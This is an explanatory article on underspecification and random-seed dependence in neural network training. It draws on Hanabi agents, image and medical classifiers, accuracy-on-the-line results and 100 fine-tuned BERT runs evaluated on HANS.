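# Underspecification and Seed Dependence as Limits on Predicting How Trained Policies Behave Off-Distribution

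## Recipes, runs and seeds: what training fixes and what it leaves open

In machine learning, underspecification means that the same training procedure could produce several models that get the same score on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. The score therefore doesn't determine how a model will behave outside the test. Researchers detect underspecification by retraining and changing only the random seed.

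Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints about a card's color or rank to build a joint score of at most 25. For *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), researchers trained agents by self-play, in which one network plays every seat, and repeated the training from scratch with the same settings. Some of the agents reached similar scores using incompatible codes for their hints. One gave color hints to mark a partner's fourth card as probably safe to discard, while another used the choice of color to show which card to play. The ten best two-player agents all averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves, but when the researchers paired them with one another, scores dropped sharply, in some cases to essentially zero. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) reports the scores as 20 to 22 points in self-play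 and 0 to 5 in mixed pairs.

Self-play never pairs an agent with an unfamiliar partner, so self-play scores could not have distinguished these agents. What, then, can anyone predict about one trained model's behavior in new conditions from knowing only how its developers trained it?

### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program starts from some initial weights, computes the network's error (the loss) on a small batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In supervised learning, the examples exist before training starts and come with the right answers, such as photographs with labels. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network serves as a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the agent observes, and nobody supplies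 the right answers. The environment responds to each action with a new situation and a reward, and the program adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode.

Language models are usually trained in two stages. Developers pretrain the network on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on far less data for a particular use. At either stage, they can hold back a random part of the data and score the model on it. This held-out test is in-distribution because it estimates performance on new data from the same source. By itself, it provides no evidence about performance off-distribution, where conditions differ systematically from those of training.

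*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw: the starting model, the data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and a policy specifying which random choices may vary. A run is one execution of the recipe and yields one model. The seed is the number from which a program generates the run's random choices. Because the data are part of the recipe, a hospital that applies a published procedure to its own patients' records has a new recipe, and the publisher's findings about the original may not carry over.

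### Where the randomness comes from

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in a supervised training run. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Many programs also randomly alter the examples, for instance by flipping an image, or use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. The low-level libraries that do the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) add tiny irregularities. Summers and Dinneen varied these sources one at a time and trained 100 small image classifiers for each, on a standard set of 60,000 pictures in ten classes. Each source alone produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and all of them together produced 0.26.

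This happens because training amplifies even the smallest differences. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network had 41.27 percent accuracy and the original had 30.85 percent. By the end of training, they had 90.12 and 90.0 percent. Across many such one-bit changes, the final models varied nearly as much as they did with all the other sources of variation present.

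Fixing the seed therefore does not fully determine the run. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that the weights of GPU runs diverged within 100 steps even with every random choice held constant, though repeated runs on a CPU gave identical predictions.

Reinforcement learning adds its own sources of variation, which Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone describe in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The environment may respond at random, and the policy samples its actions during training to explore. This randomness matters more than it would in supervised learning because the agent's actions determine what data it gets next. Two agents with slightly different early experience learn slightly different things and act differently, so their later experience differs even more. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the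 cascading effect. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares variation in the agent's starting point to nature and variation in the data it encounters to nurture. Nagarajan and colleagues obtained runs with identical weights by using a separate seed for each source of randomness and deterministic GPU arithmetic, but the same program still produced different learning curves on two machines.

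Training is so sensitive that we shouldn't expect to predict a model's behavior from its seed number. Finding out what a particular seed leads to presumably takes about as much computation as the training itself.

### Underspecification, defined

Write R for a recipe and h for the model that one run of it returns. Because of the random draw, R defines a probability distribution over models. Let L(h) be the risk of h, its expected loss on fresh in-distribution data, and collect the models whose risk lies within a small tolerance ε of the best:

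F(ε) = { h : L(h) ≤ L_best + ε }

A stress test is an evaluation on chosen off-distribution conditions, and T(h) is the score of h on it. The recipe is underspecified for T when its runs produce models in F(ε) whose T scores vary widely. This definition follows D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It makes underspecification relative to a test, so training may determine how a model behaves in fog but not in snow. How much variation counts as wide is a judgment. D'Amour and colleagues check whether the spread in stress-test scores is large compared with the in-distribution spread or the gaps between different recipes, whether in-distribution scores predict stress-test scores, and whether the spread reflects systematic differences between models.

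Their simplest example, which involves no neural network, is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection, D. Early in an outbreak, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For illustration, a disease with β = 1.2 per day and D = 1 day and another with β = 0.25 per day and D = 20 days both grow at 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. Yet the model predicts that about 1.5 percent of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and 48 percent at the peak of the second. The result a curve-fitting program returns depends on the value of D from which it starts searching, and D'Amour and colleagues obtained a wide variety of epidemics by changing only that value.

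Plain distribution shift differs from underspecification in that the training data lead every run to the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had put around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the ink did predict the label in the training data, the best in-distribution model uses it, and retraining produces the same fault. The average stress-test score is low and varies little between runs, so testing one run is enough to find the problem. Under underspecification, the data are consistent with both a sound model and a faulty one, and chance determines which one a run produces, so testing one run is little help in predicting the next. Real cases often combine the two problems, with a lower average and a wider spread, as D'Amour and colleagues found for image classifiers on corrupted photographs. Seeds can also change which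 goal an agent pursues, as *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports for agents in mazes.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned one pretrained speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of clean read speech, changing only the seed. Word error rates on held-out speech from the same source differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the best held-out score did worst. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only dropout and data order, though the hardware may have added some variation. Removing dropout left 78 percent of the spread in the study's main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups.

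Part of the explanation may be that training constrains behavior most where examples are plentiful. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compares five seeds of a Hanabi model in each category of play. The seeds nearly agreed in the common categories, and each category where they disagreed widely made up at most 0.87 percent of plays.

However, some differences between runs' scores are due to luck, because the test set is finite. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained one image classifier 60,000 times. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, but the top quarter of runs on one half of the test images scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half, so training many times and keeping the best run would have gained little. Correcting for the size of the test set reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.15 points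 to 0.033. More variation remained on shifted data. For 1,000 larger classifiers, Jordan estimated a corrected standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan does not explain why the variance is larger on shifted data.

### Three forecasts, and a limit on one of them

Someone asking how a recipe will turn out may want to know its typical behavior, such as the average stress-test score over many runs. They may want to know how much runs vary, including how often one differs greatly from the rest. Or they may care about one particular run because they are about to deploy that model.

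A recipe's average performance is a poor guide to how much its results vary across seeds. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and found no correlation between average performance and robustness to the seed among image classifiers, and a moderate one among time series forecasting models. The variation does depend on the recipe, sometimes in ways one can reason about. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, the Rainbow algorithm learned nearly the same strategy in every run, and in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), five separately trained Rainbow agents scored about as well when paired with each other as when paired with themselves. *The Hanabi Challenge* offers a possible explanation, which is that Rainbow's memory of only one past action left it few strategies to choose from.

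There is a hard limit on predicting how a particular run will behave off-distribution. In a made-up example, two recipes each produce four models, and all eight score 95 on the held-out test.

| | Stress-test scores of four runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 50, 50, 90, 90 | 70 | 400 |
| Recipe B | 78, 80, 80, 82 | 80 | 2 |

The variance of all eight scores is 226. It splits exactly into two parts. The recipe means, 70 and 80, lie 5 points either side of the overall mean of 75, which gives a variance between recipes of 25. The average variance among runs of one recipe is (400 + 2)/2 = 201. In general, with m(R) for the mean and v(R) for the variance over runs of recipe R,

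Var(T) = Var(m(R)) + E[v(R)]

where E denotes the average over recipes.

A forecaster who sees only the recipe must make the same prediction for every run of A, and the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is A's mean. Even a forecaster who knew both recipes' means exactly would have a mean squared error of 201, compared with 226 for one who did not know which recipe a model came from. The recipe therefore explains 25/226 of the variance, or 11 percent. A better theory of training cannot raise that figure if the recipe is its only input.

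A forecaster who predicts a recipe's average score is typically off by 1.4 points for B, but by 20 points for every run of A, because no run of A scores the average of 70. The right forecast for A is a distribution with half the runs at 50 and half at 90. That forecast is correct about the recipe, but a developer who trains once still has an equal chance of getting either score.

Either the seed or the recipe can account for most of the variation between runs, depending on what is measured. Ginjala and colleagues crossed three seeds with three settings of audio compression, a design choice that belongs to the recipe. The seed accounted for 85.3 percent of the variance in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3 percent. For the gender gap, compression accounted for 87.5 percent and the seed for 9.4 percent. These figures are rough because each of the nine combinations had only one run. With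 960 hours of more varied training speech, the seed's share of the variance in the ethnicity gap exceeded compression's by much less.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports three RL runs of language models for each of two reward objectives, scored on a measure of behavioral dependence. One objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the sign of the effect changed with the seed. The other gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. By the arithmetic above, the choice of objective explains about a fifth of the variance in these six values. Evaluation noise can inflate the variance between runs, but it was the smaller contributor in *The FID Lottery* (2026), where retraining an image generator moved its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from one fixed model.

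*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) provides contrary evidence from RL for writing code. It compared three recipes that differed in which tests they kept for training, running each with three seeds at two model sizes. The mix of failures, between wrong answers and programs that hit resource limits, varied much less between seeds than between recipes, so a forecast from the recipe could do well there.

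These percentages depend on which recipes the experimenter chose to compare, so they are not constants of the training method. Adding a recipe with a very different average to any of these comparisons would increase the share of variation that lies between recipes, but it would not make any single run easier to predict.

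## Image and medical classifiers retrained with new seeds

### Fifty copies of one image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues named underspecification, and much of their paper repeats one experiment in different fields. They train many models with the same existing recipe, changing only the seed, check that the models score about the same on the ordinary held-out test, and then stress-test them all.

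One of the main cases in "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour et al., 2020) uses ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. They also tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which applies common corruptions such as motion blur and low contrast to the same test photographs. On strongly pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 0.024, or 2.4 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 runs typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is about half a point on ordinary photographs and about 11 points on pixelated ones.

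Sampling error from the finite test set accounted for most of the differences between ordinary scores in Jordan's 60,000 runs, but it can't account for this spread. The standard deviation of that error is at most 0.5/√n for an accuracy score on n images, or 0.22 percentage points for the 50,000 images in this test. That is less than a tenth of the spread on pixelated photographs. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the variation on some corruptions as orders of magnitude larger than on the ordinary test. For pixelation, the factor is about 24, calculated from rounded figures.

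D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern of variation even in BiT, a bigger network pretrained on a far larger dataset of 300 million images. They fine-tuned it 30 times from the same pretrained weights, changing only the fine-tuning seed, so the differences arose entirely in this shorter second stage of training.

### Choosing a run by testing it

When runs differ this much, a developer concerned with one known condition should be able to train many models and keep the one that scores best on it. The best of 50 normally distributed scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 5.4 points for the pixelated photographs. Little of the spread is sampling error, so the chosen model should keep most of that advantage on new pixelated photographs.

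The advantage may not extend to other conditions. D'Amour and colleagues compared the runs' scores across stress tests and found that a run's score on one barely predicted its score on another. Let r be the correlation between two stress tests across runs, and s the standard deviation on the second test. Then picking the best of 50 runs on the first test raises the expected score on the second by about

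r × 2.25 × s

When r is near zero, so is the gain. A run chosen because it handles pixelation well is close to a random draw on blurred images. So the developer has to know in advance which conditions will matter and test for each of them. If there are several, few runs may do well on all of them, because results on the different tests are nearly independent.

Seed variation also weakens claims that one training recipe beats another. Suppose two recipes have the same average accuracy on pixelated photographs, and each has a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs. With one run of each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.4 × √2, or 3.4 points, so a three-point difference in either direction would be unremarkable. With ten runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.1 points. Testing on more images would not help,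 because the uncertainty comes from variation between training runs.

### Eye scans, skin photographs and patient records

D'Amour and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on two research systems intended as precursors of medical products. One detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained it with different seeds and tested the models on images from a camera type absent from the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between seeds on the new camera than would be expected from the ordinary test.

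The other system recognizes common skin conditions. Here the stress test grouped patients by estimated skin type, meaning the skin's tone and response to sunlight. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy within the skin-type groups varied. The test involved no new clinic or equipment, so an average over all patients can hide seed dependence even when the test covers the right population. This evidence is less clear than the evidence from the pixelated photographs. Each subgroup contains fewer patients than the whole test set, so its score varies more by chance, and the trained laypersons who estimated skin types from photographs may have made mistakes.

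D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. These records contain physiological signals about the patient and operational signals about the hospital, such as the timing of tests. Underspecification affected how much a model relied on each kind of signal. A model that relies on one hospital's routines could fail at another hospital with different routines. Models that predict disease from a patient's genome also varied in how well they worked for other patient populations.

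Medical researchers already address part of the problem with external validation. Before trusting a diagnostic model, they test it on data from a different source than its training data. D'Amour and Heller say these systems need this kind of testing. But if the developer later retrains with the same recipe, the new model needs its own external validation.

### When ordinary accuracy does predict accuracy elsewhere

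Substantial evidence seems to point the other way. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbors to modern neural networks, and scored each on an in-distribution test and one or more shifted tests. When they plotted one score against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line usually ran below the diagonal, so models did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount.

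The lines are straightest after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1, and 97.7 percent becomes 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variance in off-distribution scores that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes.

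| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
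| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. If this holds for the conditions a developer cares about, they can simply choose the model with the best ordinary score, because it will also be the best under those conditions.

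Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines appear. Each input x is a list of d numbers. It belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and the inputs of each class scatter evenly around a center, μ or −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers according to the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy after the probit transformation is

m = θ·μ / (σ|θ|)

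Now let the data shift. The center becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives the new transformed accuracy:

m′ = (α/γ) m + (β/γσ) (θ·Δ / |θ|)

The first term is a straight line in m. The second depends on how far the weights point along the shift. For a random direction in d dimensions, θ·Δ/|θ| is typically about 1/√d in size. Miller and colleagues used 100,000 dimensions in a simulation, which makes it about 0.003, so the second term is nearly zero and every classifier falls close to the line.

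In the same formula, two runs with equal ordinary accuracy have the same m, so they can differ on the shifted data only through the second term. Underspecification would therefore require that term to be large, which happens only if the shift is far from random relative to the weights, for example because it changes a feature that some runs use heavily and others ignore. An adversary who knows the models can choose such a shift, and Miller and colleagues note that the line can then disappear.

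### Where the line breaks

Noise can also weaken the linear trend. When Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

A made-up case with two features shows why the pattern matters. The first feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the class and has variance 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1 and has variance 0.01. One classifier uses only the first feature, and another uses only the second. Both have m = 1 and are right 84 percent of the time on the ordinary test. Adding noise with variance 0.25 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81 percent and the second's to 58 percent, because the noise variance is 25 times the second feature's own variance. If the noise variance is instead 0.25 times each feature's own variance,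 both classifiers drop to 81 percent. Whether two classifiers with the same ordinary test accuracy behave alike off-distribution can therefore depend on the kind of noise.

The starkest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. A model must detect whether a small patch contains tumor. The shifted test uses a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differ. Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent at the new one.

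Seeds explain only part of this variation, which remained high after Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs. Averaging ten runs shrinks the standard deviation due to the seed by a factor of about three, so much of what remained probably reflects differences between recipes. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Heavy data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not remove it. Patches from one slide look alike, so a large test set may amount to far fewer independent cases, which could add to the variation. When Miller and colleagues imitated this by filling a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few pictures, variation in the off-distribution scores grew.

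Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with nuisance features, which are inputs irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to make in-distribution and off-distribution accuracy negatively correlated. Choosing the model with the best ordinary score would then be worse than choosing at random. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's off-distribution error under such conditions. The speech recognition runs of Ginjala and colleagues look similar, because the seed with the best held-out score did worst on volunteers' recordings, but six runs are too few to establish a trend.

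### Whether the two findings conflict

Miller and colleagues compare models across a wide range of quality, and R² measures how far models stray from the line relative to that range. D'Amour and colleagues hold ordinary accuracy nearly fixed and measure what varies. Their 50 copies of ResNet-50 differ by about 0.1 points on the ordinary test, so a line fitted to thousands of models makes nearly the same prediction for all of them. The line can predict their average well without helping to rank them.

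Models can still differ by amounts that matter when R² is near 1. Suppose the off-distribution scores of a large collection of models have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, with about two-thirds of the models between 63 and 91 percent accuracy. If R² is 0.99, the typical distance from the fitted line is 0.5 × √0.01 = 0.05 on that scale. Near 80 percent accuracy, this is about 1.4 percentage points, or 14 times the spread of the ResNet-50 copies on the ordinary test. Both papers could therefore be right about the same shift.

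These findings would conflict if models always fell very close to the line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some shifts, such as newly collected test sets that imitate the original, every model trained in the standard way on the original data alone lies within one percentage point of it. If so, the seed can have little effect under those shifts. The conjecture does not cover every corruption, and a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated photographs would violate it if it covered pixelation. Miller and colleagues leave open which pairs of training and test conditions keep models this close to the line. A developer therefore needs some evidence that the line holds for a particular shift before relying on it, and the obvious way to get it is to score several models on labeled data from the new conditions.

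*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy in new conditions without labels. It uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be measured with only the models and some unlabeled data. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow one with nearly the same slope and intercept, so a developer can fit the line to agreement scores and use it to estimate accuracy. The method makes predictions about models that have already been trained, and it has the same weakness as the original finding, since a shift like the one in Camelyon17 has no reliable line to estimate.

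### Training models to disagree

Retraining with new seeds shows which models a training recipe produces, but it can miss models that fit the data equally well but that ordinary training never finds. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) search for those models directly by training several networks at once on the same data and penalizing them for relying on the same features.

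The penalty uses each network's input gradient, which measures how its output changes with a small change in each part of the input. For every pair of networks, Teney and colleagues add the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients to the loss. This term is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. The networks could keep this penalty low by each reacting to a few isolated pixels, so a second penalty pushes the gradients toward the ways natural images vary, which Teney and colleagues estimate from unlabeled images.

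They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house-number digit, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, all four pictures indicate the correct label, so a network could learn the task from any of them. Each of four stress tests keeps one picture informative and randomizes the other three. Ordinary training produced networks that used only the handwritten digit. They were about 99 percent accurate when the digit was informative and about 50 percent accurate, which is chance, when it was not. With both penalties and further fine-tuning, the best of eight networks on each test reached 99.7 percent for the handwritten digit, 90.9 for the house number, 81.4 for the clothing and 67.4 for the vehicle. Networks trained directly on data from each test did about as well, at 99.9, 92.4, 80.8 and 68.6 percent.

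In this example, retraining with new seeds would have revealed almost nothing, because standard training settled on the easiest feature each time. By D'Amour and colleagues' standard, this is ordinary distribution shift, like the surgical ink. Teney and colleagues still count the task as underspecified, because several solutions fit the data. Their definition matters when someone changes the training recipe, since even a modest change might lead to a different one of those solutions.

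Teney and colleagues found something similar in the Camelyon17 tissue images. The benchmark's creators had trained a network from scratch with ten seeds, and its accuracy at the unseen hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues froze all but the last layer of one of those networks and retrained that layer. Ordinary training gave 68.4 percent accuracy at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across seeds. Retraining only the last layer is a simple linear problem, so different starting points lead to nearly the same answer. The large differences between the original ten runs must therefore have come mostly from the features learned in earlier layers.

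Yet the frozen features supported much better classifiers. With the two penalties, the best of 12 classifiers averaged 81.6 percent at the test hospital, and fine-tuning and combining classifiers raised this to 82.5 percent. Other classifiers from the same procedure did worse than the ordinary one, and accuracy on the familiar hospitals did not show which classifiers would do better at the test hospital.

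These figures assume that someone picks the best classifier by its score at the test hospital. Picking by results from a different unseen hospital typically led to a different classifier, much as ImageNet models that handled one corruption well did not necessarily handle another. Teney and colleagues found that a small labeled sample from the test hospital was enough to identify the good classifiers. Accuracy on 1 percent of its images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. The labeled images serve the same purpose as a direct measurement of how long patients stay infectious would in D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic model. Without labeled images from the new hospital, Teney and colleagues had no dependable way to tell the good classifiers from the bad ones.

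## One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT with the same test score

With written language, unlike with the tissue images, researchers can sometimes guess which shortcut a model will take and write sentences that expose it. The best-known experiment on seeds in language models, from 2019, used this kind of test on BERT, which Google had released the year before.

### The word-overlap shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI is a large collection of such pairs. One shortcut that does well on it is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted 2,158 training pairs where this gives the right answer and 261 where it doesn't. In 133 of the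 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

HANS is a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates to test whether models use word overlap to judge if one sentence implies another. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on word overlap will say it does. HANS also tests for two narrower shortcuts. A model using the first treats any unbroken stretch of the premise as implied, so it would say that "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". A model using the second treats any complete clause in the premise as implied, so it would say that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

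Each shortcut gives the right answer for only half of its pairs. HANS has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent. A BERT fine-tuned on MNLI was right on nearly all the pairs where the shortcuts work, but it did far worse than guessing on the pairs where they fail, including getting every pair with subject and object swapped wrong.

### What changed between the runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same data. The runs differed in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of three answers.

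All 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI's 9,815 held-out sentence pairs. They also made similar mistakes. On average, two runs agreed on 93.1 percent of the pairs, whereas two models with 84 percent accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 72 percent. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs, and all were wrong on 526.

On HANS, the runs differed most on pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but the premise does not imply it. Accuracy over all such pairs ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The table breaks this down by sentence type.

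| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
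| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |

Each row is based on 1,000 pairs, so the sampling error in a run's score has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. Every run was right on at least 93 percent of the word-overlap pairs where the premise does imply the hypothesis, so the best runs did not gain by answering "does not imply" indiscriminately.

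A forecaster who knew this recipe's exact average score on swapped sentences would still typically miss a single run's score by 17 points. The average is enough for the passive sentences in the last row because every run fails on them. Testing one run would have revealed that problem, as with the surgical ink in the skin photographs. One recipe can therefore produce both predictable and unpredictable failures on sentences that look much alike to a person.

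McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, and that nothing in the recipe favors one over another, so the starting weights and the data order decide where a run ends up. They propose models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data that covers more kinds of sentence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* gives some support for changing the data, since it reports that adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained model, and McCoy and colleagues expected that repeating the pretraining as well might increase the variation.

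### Two regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such minima in the same 100 models. Think of every possible setting of a network's weights as a place on a map and the loss there as the height of the ground. For two trained models with weights A and B, they computed the loss at evenly spaced blends αA + (1 − α)B, with α running from 0 to 1. If the two models sit in the same valley, the ground between them stays low. If they sit in different valleys, the path crosses a ridge. The height of the ridge is

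BH(A, B) = max over α of [ L(αA + (1 − α)B) − (αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)) ]

where L is the loss on ordinary MNLI data. Juneja and colleagues took the highest ridge on any stretch of the line as the distance between two models, and then let a standard clustering algorithm split the models into two groups.

One group had 88 runs and the other had 12. The larger group averaged 30.1 percent on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The smaller group averaged 9.6 percent on those pairs, and none of its runs scored above about 16 percent. On MNLI, the larger group averaged 84.4 percent and the smaller group 83.9 percent.

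The smaller group behaves as if it ignores word order and grammar, but runs in the larger group tend to fall for the clause shortcut, as in the example of the sleeping artist. The smaller group did better on those pairs, and Juneja and colleagues attribute this to its runs not having learned about clauses at all.

Further training does not seem to bring the groups together. In a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, runs near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger group, but runs well inside either group moved deeper into it as training went on. This suggests that one could predict a run's final behavior partway through training. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths of nearly constant loss between the regions, so the regions are separate only along straight lines.

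This differs from earlier reports on image classifiers, where models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually end up in one region. The classifiers of photographs and tissue images in the previous section may therefore not split this way, though their runs also vary.

### Where the runs part ways inside the network

BERT is a stack of 12 layers, each transforming the output of the one below. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten runs with the best scores on the word-overlap part of HANS and the ten with the worst. They built hybrids by feeding the output of one run's lower layers directly into another run's upper layers, and measured the hybrids' accuracy on MNLI.

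Hybrids that switched from one run to the other in the early layers lost almost no accuracy, whichever runs they combined. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first run, a hybrid of a good run and a bad one lost considerable accuracy, while a hybrid of two good runs or two bad ones still lost almost none. In a separate comparison on MNLI sentences, the layer outputs of good and bad runs also diverged in these late layers. The runs therefore seem to process sentences similarly at first and differ in how they use the result.

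A study of a single fine-tuned BERT offers a possible reason. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) switched off half of the model's parts in 12 different ways, each chosen to keep its answers on MNLI about the same. All 12 reduced networks scored within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their scores on HANS pairs with a clause after "if" ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent.

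Every reduced network contained the same nine attention heads, the parts that let a network relate one word to another, even the smaller networks that failed HANS almost entirely. Four of the nine link words that occur in both sentences. Accuracy on HANS rose late in training, long after MNLI accuracy had leveled off, and as it rose, matching the full model's performance took more of the model's parts. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to match words and later adds heads that build on the matching. Removing the nine heads made HANS accuracy drop sharply, so deleting the shortcut does not repair the model. If all 100 runs learn the same word matching and differ in what they add to it, that would explain why they share their early layers, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not compare the runs.

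### Identifying a run's rule without the stress test

For these 100 models, ordinary data helps predict each run's behavior on HANS. Juneja and colleagues formed their groups using only MNLI loss, and the training examples worked as well as held-out ones. But by the variance formula from the first section, the difference between the group averages accounts for only 29 percent of the variance in accuracy on the misleading word-overlap pairs. The rest is variation within groups, nearly all of it in the larger one. If that group's scores are roughly normal, about nine of its 88 runs also score below 16 percent.

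Juneja and colleagues got better predictions from a graded measure that compares each run's distances from the centers of the two groups. Its correlation with HANS accuracy had an absolute value of 0.65 when they estimated the loss from 256 examples, and was stronger with 512. The measure therefore explains at least 42 percent of the variance in HANS accuracy, which makes it useful for ranking runs but imprecise for predicting any one run's accuracy. MNLI accuracy is a weaker guide, since the best run in the smaller group scored only 0.2 points below the larger group's average.

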